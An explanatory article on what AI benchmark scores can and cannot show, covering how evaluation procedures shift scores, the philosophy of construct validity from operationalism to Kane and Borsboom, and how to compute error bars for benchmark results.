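# What an AI evaluation can show about capability beyond the test itself

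## What a test records and what is claimed from it

An AI evaluation is a test in which an AI system attempts a set of tasks under stated conditions and a scoring rule turns its outputs into a number. A benchmark is an evaluation published in a standard form so that others can run it on other systems and compare the scores. Most new benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Developers use the scores to see whether a new model improves on the last one, buyers use them to choose between products, and safety researchers use evaluations to look for abilities that could do harm.

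Benchmarks began with modest aims. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces them to the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Researchers had promised to solve translation and object recognition within a few years and had not come close. DARPA turned to narrow problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for scoring them. Claims about what benchmarks measure have since grown broader. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes tests that are said to measure anything from expertise in one subject to "general intelligence".

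A score records what one system did on certain tasks under certain conditions. It cannot settle a broader claim about the system's capability without further assumptions.

### An example: 450 problems out of 500

Suppose that a developer gives a language model 500 arithmetic word problems. A typical one reads: a baker packs rolls in bags of 12 and sells 7 bags in the morning and 5 in the afternoon; how many rolls does she sell? The model answers 450 of the 500 correctly, so its score is 90%. Each question is an item. The evaluation procedure is everything that the developer had to settle in order to get the number:

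- the items: which 500 problems;
- the instructions: the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, and the settings under which the model runs, such as the maximum length of an answer;
- the tools: whether the model may use a calculator, or write and run code;
- the number of attempts at each problem, and which of them count;
- the scoring rule: how a program finds the final answer in the model's text, and what it accepts as correct.

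A change to any of these can change the score of an unchanged model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran a real test much like the invented one. It used Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and the 1,319 test items of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Verma first varied only the maximum answer length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 0.08% (one problem) with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256, and 93.18% with 1,024. The model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the short limits cut it off too early.

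Verma then saved one set of answers and changed only the program that picked out the final number. A rule that took the last number in the text gave a score of 90.37%. A rule that accepted only the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and one that looked for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%. On 500 problems, the difference between the highest and lowest scores is the difference between about 450 and about 270 correct answers.

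Tools matter because solving a word problem requires both choosing the right calculation and carrying it out. In the GSM8K paper, the model had a calculator so that arithmetic slips wouldn't affect the result. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the benchmark itself specify whether models get one. Otherwise one laboratory can test with a calculator and another without, and both can publish their scores under the same benchmark name.

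The number of attempts allowed per problem affects both how high a score is and what it means. Two models can each score about 90% with one attempt per problem but score differently with four. The first makes random errors, with a 10% chance of one on every attempt at every problem. With four attempts, it would score 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, if one success is enough, and 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if all four must be right. The second always fails the same 10% of problems and always solves the rest, so it would score 90% under both rules.

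Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Each model had 16 attempts per group, four for each variant. All five succeeded at least once in every group, but on average they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of groups. The exam includes only questions that some model had already failed, so the gap between the two measures is probably wider than it would be on easy questions in general.

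Other parts of the procedure are ones that few people would think to report. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the score of a model m as

S(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

where D is the set of questions, P the prompt, I the way the tester runs the model, E the extraction and marking of the answers, and A the rule that combines the marks. The model is one input among several. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, the software for one of them stopped every answer at the first line break. One model put a line break into its preliminary reasoning, so the software recorded empty answers, and a repair raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

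Failures on that scale are unusual. When Berriche and colleagues compared rules for reading the same answers, the largest effect on a model's score was 79.7 points, but the median was 1.3. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Pape, Evertz and Schönherr tested five models, changing only the software that runs them. On GSM8K, one model's score moved by 16.6 points and another's by 10.2, while the other three moved by less than half a point. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the scores of four models on two benchmarks differed by an average of 2.4 points between the programming interface that testers use and the chat page that the public uses. The choice of procedure often changes a score by a point or two and occasionally distorts it badly, and a tester has to read the answers to find out which has happened.

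### The claims that people build on a score

People make at least five claims from a result like 450 out of 500. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. The model got 90% on this test.
2. It would get about 90% on similar problems.
3. It can reason mathematically.
4. It will do quantitative work reliably.
5. It is generally intelligent.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an inference as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together support an inference I. Every claim in the list uses the same measurement, so the claims differ only in the assumptions they require.

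Even a bare record of a test result is accurate only if the procedure ran as described and the answer key is right. Berriche and colleagues selected questions on which most models disagreed with the key and had an automated checker examine 998 of them, which confirmed errors in 238. Because they selected questions for this disagreement, that proportion is not an error rate for whole benchmarks.

Someone who expects about 90% on similar problems is generalising from the test items to others of the same kind. This assumes that the 500 items are a fair sample of a defined larger set, that the model did not see them in training, and that there are enough of them to keep sampling error small. It also assumes that someone has specified what "similar" covers. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic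 easy, so a score on those questions would not predict performance with larger numbers.

Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an ability that testers want to measure but cannot observe directly. The claim that the model has it assumes that the right answers came from reasoning and that word problems are a good stand-in for mathematical reasoning as a whole. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also "grue", a word for things that are either green and examined before a certain future date or blue and not examined before it. Both descriptions fit the evidence, but they imply different colours for the first emerald examined after that date. In the same way, 450 right answers fit "reasons mathematically", "solves short problems with small whole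 numbers" and "recognises the patterns of textbook problems". Another 500 problems from the same source would not distinguish between these descriptions, though a different sort of problem might.

A score of 90% on a reasoning test is the share of items answered correctly, not an amount of reasoning. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes this point about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. A score of 82% on an agent benchmark does not show that the agent has 82% of the intended capability.

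The claim about quantitative work extrapolates from the test to different tasks. An analyst has to find the figures, notice that two of them conflict and decide what to calculate, and none of the 500 problems requires that. The word "reliably" makes the claim even harder to support. If a job took 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going right, and nobody caught the mistakes, the whole job would go right about 12% of the time. The developer also tested a model, whereas the work would come from a product built on the model, often with a person checking it. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each link in such a chain does not amount to good evidence for the whole chain, since the conclusion of one study may not match the starting point of the next. Sellers of legal research tools, for instance, advertised them as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because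 of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

This claim doesn't depend on the one about reasoning. An employer might find that scores on the 500 problems predict good work without having any view on what ability produces the scores or the work.

Claiming general intelligence requires the largest assumption, that a model skilled at word problems is also skilled at every other kind of task. Five hundred arithmetic problems provide no evidence about whether that is true. Kelly and colleagues built their test from cases where this assumption fails. When the best systems were contributing to research mathematics, models from several companies could not say how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

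People also draw negative conclusions from tests. If a second model gets only 50 of the 500 problems right, someone may conclude that it cannot do such problems. That assumes the procedure gave the model a chance to show its ability. Verma's 8-token run is a counterexample, because the model got one problem right out of 1,319 but solved more than nine in ten when it had room to write. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the same inference on a larger scale. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used years of survey data to predict how teenagers' lives had turned out. The best score on any outcome was 0.23, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. To infer that life outcomes are unpredictable, one has to assume that the models were varied enough, that there was enough data, and that the survey had asked about the right things.

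### Operationalism

One response to all these assumptions is to claim nothing beyond what the test recorded. The physicist Percy Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, held that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations", the ones we use to measure it. Philosophers call this view operationalism. On this view, length is what we get when we lay a rod end to end along an object and count. If we measure a distance another way, such as by timing a beam of light, we are using a second concept, which strictly should have its own name. Bridgman was reacting to Einstein. Physicists had assumed, without asking how anyone would check, that "simultaneous" had a fixed meaning for distant events, and relativity showed that it did not.

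For the model with 450 right answers, operationalism makes the first claim safe, because "word-problem ability" means whatever this procedure yields and there is no further fact about which the score could be wrong. But it supports no claim about other tasks. Bridgman wrote that physical concepts are "undefined and meaningless in regions as yet untouched by experiment", and on that view word-problem ability is undefined even for a 501st problem until the model has tried it. He accepted that people will talk about untested regions anyway, but called such talk "conventionalised extrapolation" and said that only future experiment could justify it. Oddly, operationalism also implies that Verma's three ways of reading the same answers would define three abilities, and it would make no sense to ask which of them measured word-problem ability best.

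The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) sets out the objections that turned most philosophers against the doctrine. Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, so nobody can ask whether a test measures what it should. Carl Hempel objected that concepts would multiply without end, whereas science aims for a simple, unified account. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context. In 1927 he had already allowed two methods to share one name if they gave the same numbers wherever both applied.

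Psychologists came to use a milder version, in which an operational definition is a provisional statement of how they are measuring something. Other measures of the same thing are then possible, and this one may turn out to be poor. A benchmark's makers can do the same, but then they must define the ability and give readers some reason to think that the tasks measure it.

### How benchmark papers support their claims

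Bean and colleagues checked how often benchmark papers provide either. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the ability its authors named, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

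Most of the papers set out to measure something broader than what their tests record. The reviewers classed 321 of the targets as general capabilities, such as reasoning, and 118 as specific applications. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. (In the appendix tallies, contested outnumbers widely agreed by 225 to 203, apparently because the tallies include papers that offered no definition.) Some evidence of construct validity, meaning support for reading the score as a measure of the named ability, appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compared results, so the rest gave readers no help in judging whether one model's small lead over another was due to chance.

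The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. There was much less evidence that results carried over to real work. 23 papers compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, and in another 119 cases the reviewers thought the benchmark was already realistic.

These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers independently read a random 46 of the papers and agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its target. That was a yes-or-no question, so they would have agreed 50% of the time by tossing coins. They agreed 49% of the time on whether the definition was contested and 54% on evidence of validity, which is somewhat better than it looks because those questions had more than two possible answers. The paper gives no agreement figure for the use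 of statistics, which takes less judgement to assess.

The reviewers did agree 93% of the time on whether authors' claims stayed within the scope of their own definitions, answering yes 435 times and no 18 times. Open overclaiming is therefore rare in these papers, but a claim can match its definition even when the tasks cover only part of what was defined. A mild example is GSM8K, which its makers offered as a way to probe the informal reasoning of language models. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a measure of logical reasoning.

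## What makes a test of an ability valid

Only about half of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that their tasks measure the intended ability. Psychologists cannot directly observe reasoning or anxiety in people, so they have argued since the 1950s about what such evidence should look like. A test might be valid if its scores behave as a theory of the ability predicts, if a sound argument leads from the scores to a conclusion, or if the ability exists and causes the differences in scores.

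### Predictions from a theory

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before they publish a test. Psychologists already had two ways to check a test. They could compare scores with an outcome people cared about, such as later job success, or show that the questions were a fair sample of defined material, such as the words on a spelling list. Neither works for a test of anxiety, because no single outcome is the same thing as anxiety and nobody can list everything an anxious person does. The committee introduced the term construct validity for such cases, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to establish it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*.

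In their invented example, scores on a test, X, have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relation, and 0 is none.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But someone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition and ambitious students hate to fail. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If X measures anxiety, it should also correlate with how tense the students seem to their friends and with how badly electric shocks disrupt their thinking, and in the example it does (0.45 and 0.55). If X measures ambition, it should correlate with the careers that students aim for, and it does not.

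Cronbach and Meehl call the web of such relations a nomological network. It links a construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things that people can observe. The construct gets its meaning from these links, so its meaning is vague when there are few of them. Two procedures measure the same thing if the theory ties both to the same construct. Physicists, for example, speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways. Bridgman's operationalism could not account for this, because it gave every measuring procedure its own concept.

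Validity in this sense comes in degrees, and correlations can sometimes put rough limits on it. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. Suppose that a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that the theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the variation in the creativity scores (leaving out random noise) reflects something other than creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that calls for creativity, then 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit on the share that reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

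When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of the prediction. The failure alone does not show which explanation is right. A researcher may revise the test or the theory, but then has to check the revision on new data, since almost anyone can adjust a theory to fit results they already have. A run of successful predictions does not prove the interpretation either, and Cronbach and Meehl write that a construct is "at best adopted".

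Their method also needs people to agree on what the construct is. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assaults and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Benchmark users disagree in the same way about "reasoning". Some use it to mean following valid steps, and others use it to mean getting new problems right by any method.

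### The argument from a score to a decision

A theory of the ability being tested does not settle whether people should use scores to decide who gets a job or a university place. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restates a 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on scores. Validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test, because scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting, as well as on the questions. Even decades of evidence supporting a maths exam for schoolchildren would not automatically carry over to language models. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, reports that the joint standards of the American associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement define validity in much the same way.

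Messick names two threats to a test's validity. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as a mathematics test made up of 500 arithmetic word problems leaves out geometry and proof. In construct-irrelevant variance, scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. Poor readers score too low on a test of subject knowledge that is hard to read, and pupils score too high on a reading test if they already know the passage. Whether a reason is irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct. Skill at explaining mathematics might be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics calls "mathematical power".

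Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence about validity, the most disputed part of his view. If a test keeps capable people out of a job because it is needlessly hard to read, he treats that as a fault in the measurement. He treats harm from a test that accurately describes a real difference as a problem of social policy.

All this gives a tester a lot to investigate but little help in choosing where to start. Kane observed in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) that the literature said more about how to collect each kind of evidence than about which kinds a particular case needs. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) gives the developed version of the remedy. The tester writes down every inference between the test-taker's answers and the final claim, with the assumptions behind each, and then checks whether the argument is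 complete and its assumptions plausible. Brennan's *Commentary* on that paper (2013) lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a company wants to prepare its invoices with the model that solved 450 of the 500 word problems.

| Step | Conclusion | Evidence that it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model solved 450 of the 500 problems | People read a sample of the full answers and compare their marks with the program's; someone checks the answer key; the records show that no answer stopped early |
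| Generalisation | It would solve about 90% of other problems of this kind | An account of how the developer chose the problems; enough of them to make chance differences small; results on new problems that the model cannot have seen |
| Extrapolation | It would calculate invoices well | A comparison, across several models, of scores on the problems with accuracy on real invoices, including ones with missing or conflicting figures |
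| Decision | The company should let it send invoices unchecked | The cost of a wrong invoice; the error rate of the present method; whether some customers would get more errors than others; what staff stop noticing once they rely on the model |

Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if one span fails. The last step needs its own evidence even when the others are sound. A model that gets 90% of invoices right would still send out 100 wrong ones in every 1,000. The company might reasonably accept that the 90% figure is accurate but refuse to use the model without checking its invoices. Kane states that a sound interpretation of a score does not justify a use of it, and that a use can be rejected without necessarily discrediting the interpretation.

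None of these steps requires a claim about reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that if a developer wants to say the model reasons mathematically, Kane also asks for a theory of what that ability is and how it relates to other abilities. The test data must then cover the observable behaviour that the theory links to the ability. These requirements are close to what Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

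Freiesleben and Zezulka build on this method in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. One of their cases is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers treated for years as the measure of progress in their field. The reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The question is whether this drop meant machines were getting better at classifying images in general.

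The evidence is mixed at nearly every step. Researchers who rebuilt the test set by the original method found that models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs but kept the same order. Another team tried 16 models on other collections of images and again found the order almost unchanged, though absolute scores often fall sharply after small changes to the images. Freiesleben and Zezulka add a step called conceptualisation, which Kane treats as part of extrapolation. It involves checking whether the benchmark's task matches what people mean by image classification. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but about a fifth of the photographs have several plausible ones, so the scoring rule lets a model make five guesses. A model gets full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", because only one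 guess has to match the label.

They conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which of two models classifies images better, but not about how often a model would misclassify images in general. Narrowing the claim this way is the last step of their procedure.

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) cites Borsboom and other critics of the argument-based view, who object that it makes validity too broad. Under this view, judging validity involves statistical error, office politics and fairness to customers, so it is hard to say when anyone has shown that the test measures the ability. The view also makes validity depend on what people know. A test can gain or lose validity when someone publishes a new study, even though neither the test nor the ability has changed. Messick accepted this and called validity "an evolving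 property".

### The ability as a cause

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions, since heat is real and makes the mercury expand. Under this definition, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence that it is.

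On this view, "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. But a tape measure does not measure vocabulary, however well height predicts it, because learning a word does not make a child taller.

For a maths benchmark to be valid, models must differ in a real property, mathematical reasoning, and those differences must cause the differences in their scores. AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists in checking this, because they can change a component inside a model and run the test again. Freiesleben finds the results of this approach too narrow so far. Researchers had traced mechanisms for facts about where places are, for the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge and for addition, but for nothing as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also doubts that it is clear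 what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways we associate with it.

Even a well-supported cause may explain less than it seems to. In an earlier paper, *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from test scores, can cause differences between people without being a cause at work inside any one person. The same could hold for language models. More training on mathematics might explain why one model outscores another on every maths test, but it would not show how either model solves a problem.

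The main objection to the causal definition is that it rules out too much. If researchers can't show that reasoning exists in a model, they can't claim to have measured it, and anyone who followed the definition strictly would stop talking about the capabilities of language models. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because talking about capabilities can help people describe and predict what models do, whether or not the ability is a real thing inside the model.

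### Scores that predict for unknown reasons

An employer may find that applicants who do well at a wooden block puzzle turn out to be good workers. The employer does not care about blocks and, as Cronbach and Meehl say, need not care what the puzzle measures.

Cronbach and Meehl also give a real example, the Pd ("psychopathic deviate") scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long personality questionnaire. Psychologists developed the scale on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and nurses whose supervisors thought them unafraid of mental patients. High scores also predicted dropping out of high school. Cronbach and Meehl invite the reader to write one description of behaviour that covers both the hunters and the actors. Yet they say any clinician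 who knew the questionnaire could have guessed all these results in advance.

The evidence is weaker than the list suggests, because the scale predicted delinquency only weakly and a difference between two groups' average scores may not help much in judging one person. Still, the results need some explanation. Cronbach and Meehl take them as modest support for a sketchy theory of the trait, because the predictions were so varied and came out right. Under Kane's method, a school could defend using the scale to spot likely dropouts without naming the trait, if the evidence for that use were good. Under Borsboom and colleagues' definition, the results don't settle whether the scale is valid, because one attribute may lie behind them all or the questions may pick up several unrelated ones.

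This matters most when someone wants to use the scores in a new situation. A counsellor often has to forecast how a person will behave in circumstances that no study has covered, and can't tell from past correlations alone whether those correlations will hold there. The employer with the wooden blocks couldn't tell whether the puzzle would still work for a different job. Similarly, a benchmark that has predicted good office work from one generation of models might not do so for the next, if developers train those models differently.

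### Judging a reasoning benchmark

The three accounts of validity can disagree about the same benchmark. Suppose researchers give a reasoning benchmark to 100 models, and the scores correlate with other tests as a theory of reasoning predicts. The researchers then look inside the models and find that each solves the items with thousands of unrelated shortcuts. The benchmark fails the standard of Borsboom and colleagues, because no single attribute produces the differences in scores. Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers, since a maths test on which students mostly lose marks by misreading the questions is not purely a maths test. But on their account, the shortcuts would count against the benchmark only if the theory of reasoning made some claim about how a reasoner gets to the answer. A company that follows Kane, and has checked the scores against its own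 finished work, could keep using them for that work.

Now suppose researchers find one mechanism that carries out inferences in several steps. Weakening it lowers a model's benchmark score, strengthening it raises the score, and models differ in how strong it is. But the scores don't predict how models do on any other task. Borsboom and colleagues could reasonably call the benchmark a valid measure of whatever the mechanism does. Cronbach and Meehl would take the failed predictions as a reason to doubt the test or the theory. For Kane, the extrapolation step would fail, so the scores couldn't support any claim about work outside the test.

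A tester who reports "evidence of construct validity" for a benchmark needs to say what kind of evidence it is. Correlations with other tests do not show that the ability causes the scores, and evidence that it does would not show that the scores are useful.

### A network for language models

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's approach currently suits language models best. It requires testers to define reasoning, which the argument-based view leaves largely open, but not to show that reasoning exists inside a model. It may even be easier to apply to models than to people, because a model can take another benchmark at any time, while psychologists struggle to get the same volunteers through dozens of tests.

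The tester would begin with a theory and write the benchmark afterwards. Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and a general factor at the top. The tester would then:

1. define reasoning as a weighted set of tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, working through syllogisms and planning several moves ahead;
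2. build a benchmark for each task, and check that it covers the task and agrees with other benchmarks for the same task;
3. combine the results into a reasoning score, and see whether it relates to scores for other abilities as the theory predicts;
4. revise the benchmarks or the theory if it does not.

In people, reasoning ability correlates with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, but only weakly with emotional intelligence. Models' scores on a reasoning benchmark should likewise correlate with their scores on tests of working memory, and only weakly with their scores on tests of emotional intelligence. If they do, the tester can say that the benchmark measures reasoning as defined by the theory that predicts these correlations.

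Some studies have found a mismatch, with models that score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it could lead researchers to dismiss results that might show a theory of human abilities does not fit machines. A model that writes out its steps can look back at them, so it may not need much working memory. In that case, both benchmarks could be sound and the theory could be wrong about language models. Freiesleben does allow that the theory may need to change for them.

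The record in psychology is also discouraging. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, finds that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendation to quantify validity with networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben might answer that this is a failure of practice, and that it is avoidable for models because they are easy to test. But testing supplies correlations, and a network also needs a theory that predicts them in advance.

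Hardly any such theory exists for machine abilities. Freiesleben and Zezulka acknowledge that it remains unclear how language models do what they do, and whether comparing it with human thought makes sense. Any proposed theory would need thorough testing before it could support a benchmark. Testers can still use a network taken from human psychology to check whether a model does what people expect of it. People who hear that a model "reasons well" will expect from it what they would expect from a person who reasons well, and Freiesleben wants the technical meaning to stay close to that. If those expectations turn out wrong, testers will know that the word misleads people, but they will still need another theory to find out what the scores measure.

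## From the questions asked to other questions of the same kind

Going from 450 right answers out of 500 to "about 90% on similar problems" is the generalisation step in Kane's argument. A tester can justify it the way a pollster justifies a claim about all voters from a sample of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models. Miller assumes that the questions in a test are drawn at random from a much larger collection, most of which nobody has seen. The model's test score is then an estimate of the average score it would get on the whole collection.

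### The margin of error

Give each item a 1 if the model gets it right and a 0 if it does not. If p is the share of the whole collection that the model would get right, the score on one randomly chosen item has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the test score and p:

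SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows p, so the developer uses the observed value, 0.9. For 500 items, this gives √(0.09/500) = √0.00018 ≈ 0.0134, or about 1.3 percentage points.

If many developers each drew their own 500 problems, their scores would form roughly a bell curve around p, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of p. The 95% interval for this test is 90% plus or minus 2.6 points, or about 87.4% to 92.6%. Intervals calculated this way contain p about 95% of the time. The developer would need four times as many problems to halve the margin.

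Suppose a second model solves 460 of the same 500 problems. Its lead is 2 points, but if the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that lead is 3.5 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Miller recommends comparing the models item by item instead, because models tend to fail the same questions. If both models fail the same 35 problems, while the first alone fails another 15 and the second alone another 5, the margin falls to 1.7 points, and chance is no longer a good explanation. Few benchmark papers check this. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, re-analysed one public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

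Confidence intervals based on the bell curve are unreliable when a test is short. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of models whose true accuracy they had set themselves. With 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. A model that solved all 15 problems on a competition test would get an interval of 100% plus or minus zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other formulas, such as the Wilson interval, which for 15 out of 15 runs from about 80% to 100%. For 450 out of 500, the Wilson interval runs from 87.1% to 92.3%, which is close to the bell-curve interval, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

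### Items that resemble each other

The calculation so far treats the 500 problems as independent. Suppose instead that the developer wrote 100 templates and made five problems from each by changing the names and numbers. A model that fails one problem about bags of rolls is more likely to fail the other four, so five answers from one template carry less information than five answers to unrelated problems.

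Miller's formula for this case adds a term to the variance for every pairing of an item with a relative. Each of the 500 problems has four relatives, which makes 2,000 terms. If answers within a template have a correlation of 0.5, each term is worth 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045 on average, and the variance of the score becomes

0.00018 + (2,000 × 0.045)/500² = 0.00018 + 0.00036 = 0.00054

The variance has tripled, so the standard error rises to 2.3 points and the interval widens to about 85.4% to 94.6%, the same as the developer would have got from 167 independent problems. With m variants per template and a correlation of r, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. If r were 1, the 500 problems would give only as much precision as 100 independent ones.

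Miller measured how much the standard error rises on real benchmarks when the calculation allows for related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth. A tester has to estimate from the answers how strongly results on related questions are correlated, because the number of questions per passage does not determine this.

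### Which questions the margin covers

If the developer drew the 500 problems at random from a bank of 20,000 textbook problems, the interval applies to the model's accuracy on all 20,000, assuming the 500 were not in its training data. It does not cover another publisher's problems or the sums that come up in a shop. A larger sample from the same bank would narrow the interval but would not extend it to problems outside the bank.

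The interval also depends on how common each kind of problem is. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. Its overall success rate is 35% if the first task makes up three quarters of the work, and 50% if the two tasks are equally common.

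Many benchmarks are not drawn from a larger bank of questions. Among the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 43.3% used items that the benchmark's creators had written by hand, and 42.6% took items from earlier benchmarks. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it for all of them, while 12.3% used only datasets that were easy to get. When researchers write questions until they have enough, the population is at best "questions that these researchers would have written", and nobody can list those or draw more of them at random. Miller accepts this and calls the population hypothetical. Treating the questions as a random sample from it can still be useful, because the resulting margin of error gives a minimum for the uncertainty, but that margin leaves out any error from an unrepresentative choice of questions.

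Some evidence suggests that the choice of questions is often unrepresentative. According to *Line Goes Up?* (2025), different models' results on the prompts of a single benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the prompts are similar in meaning. Such a benchmark covers fewer kinds of problem than its number of prompts suggests.

Reynolds gives the example of a legal benchmark that supplies all the documents the model needs. A high score supports a claim about further questions written under the same rules, but it is no evidence about whether the model can find the current law for itself. Even the claim about similar questions needs more support, so Reynolds suggests keeping back whole templates for the final test, so that the model faces forms of problem the developer did not use while building it.

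A tester can also limit the claim to the benchmark itself. NIST, the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the fixed set of questions) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider set of similar ones) in its 2026 announcement *New Report*. If a model gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy on the 500 problems is exactly 90%, with no margin of error. The 2.6-point margin applies to its generalized accuracy. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a benchmark while the evidence that it is better on similar questions remains weak.

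Running the model several times on each item helps with the first kind of accuracy more than with the second. Milletarì and Kundu write the variance of the average score over M items, with N attempts at each, as

(τ² + σ²/N)/M

where τ² is how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and σ² is the average variance of a single attempt at a given item. More attempts shrink σ²/N towards zero, but τ²/M remains until the tester adds items. In an example of Miller's, the model's chance of success on an item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two attempts per item then cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

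### Different wordings of the same question

Most benchmarks contain each question in one wording. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe benchmark writing as two rounds of sampling. The writer picks a question, then one of the many ways people might ask it. The same few people, or the same program, usually choose all the wordings, so the wordings are not independent draws. If a model happens to do well with their style, its score will be higher than if other people had worded the same questions, and adding more questions in that style will not correct the error.

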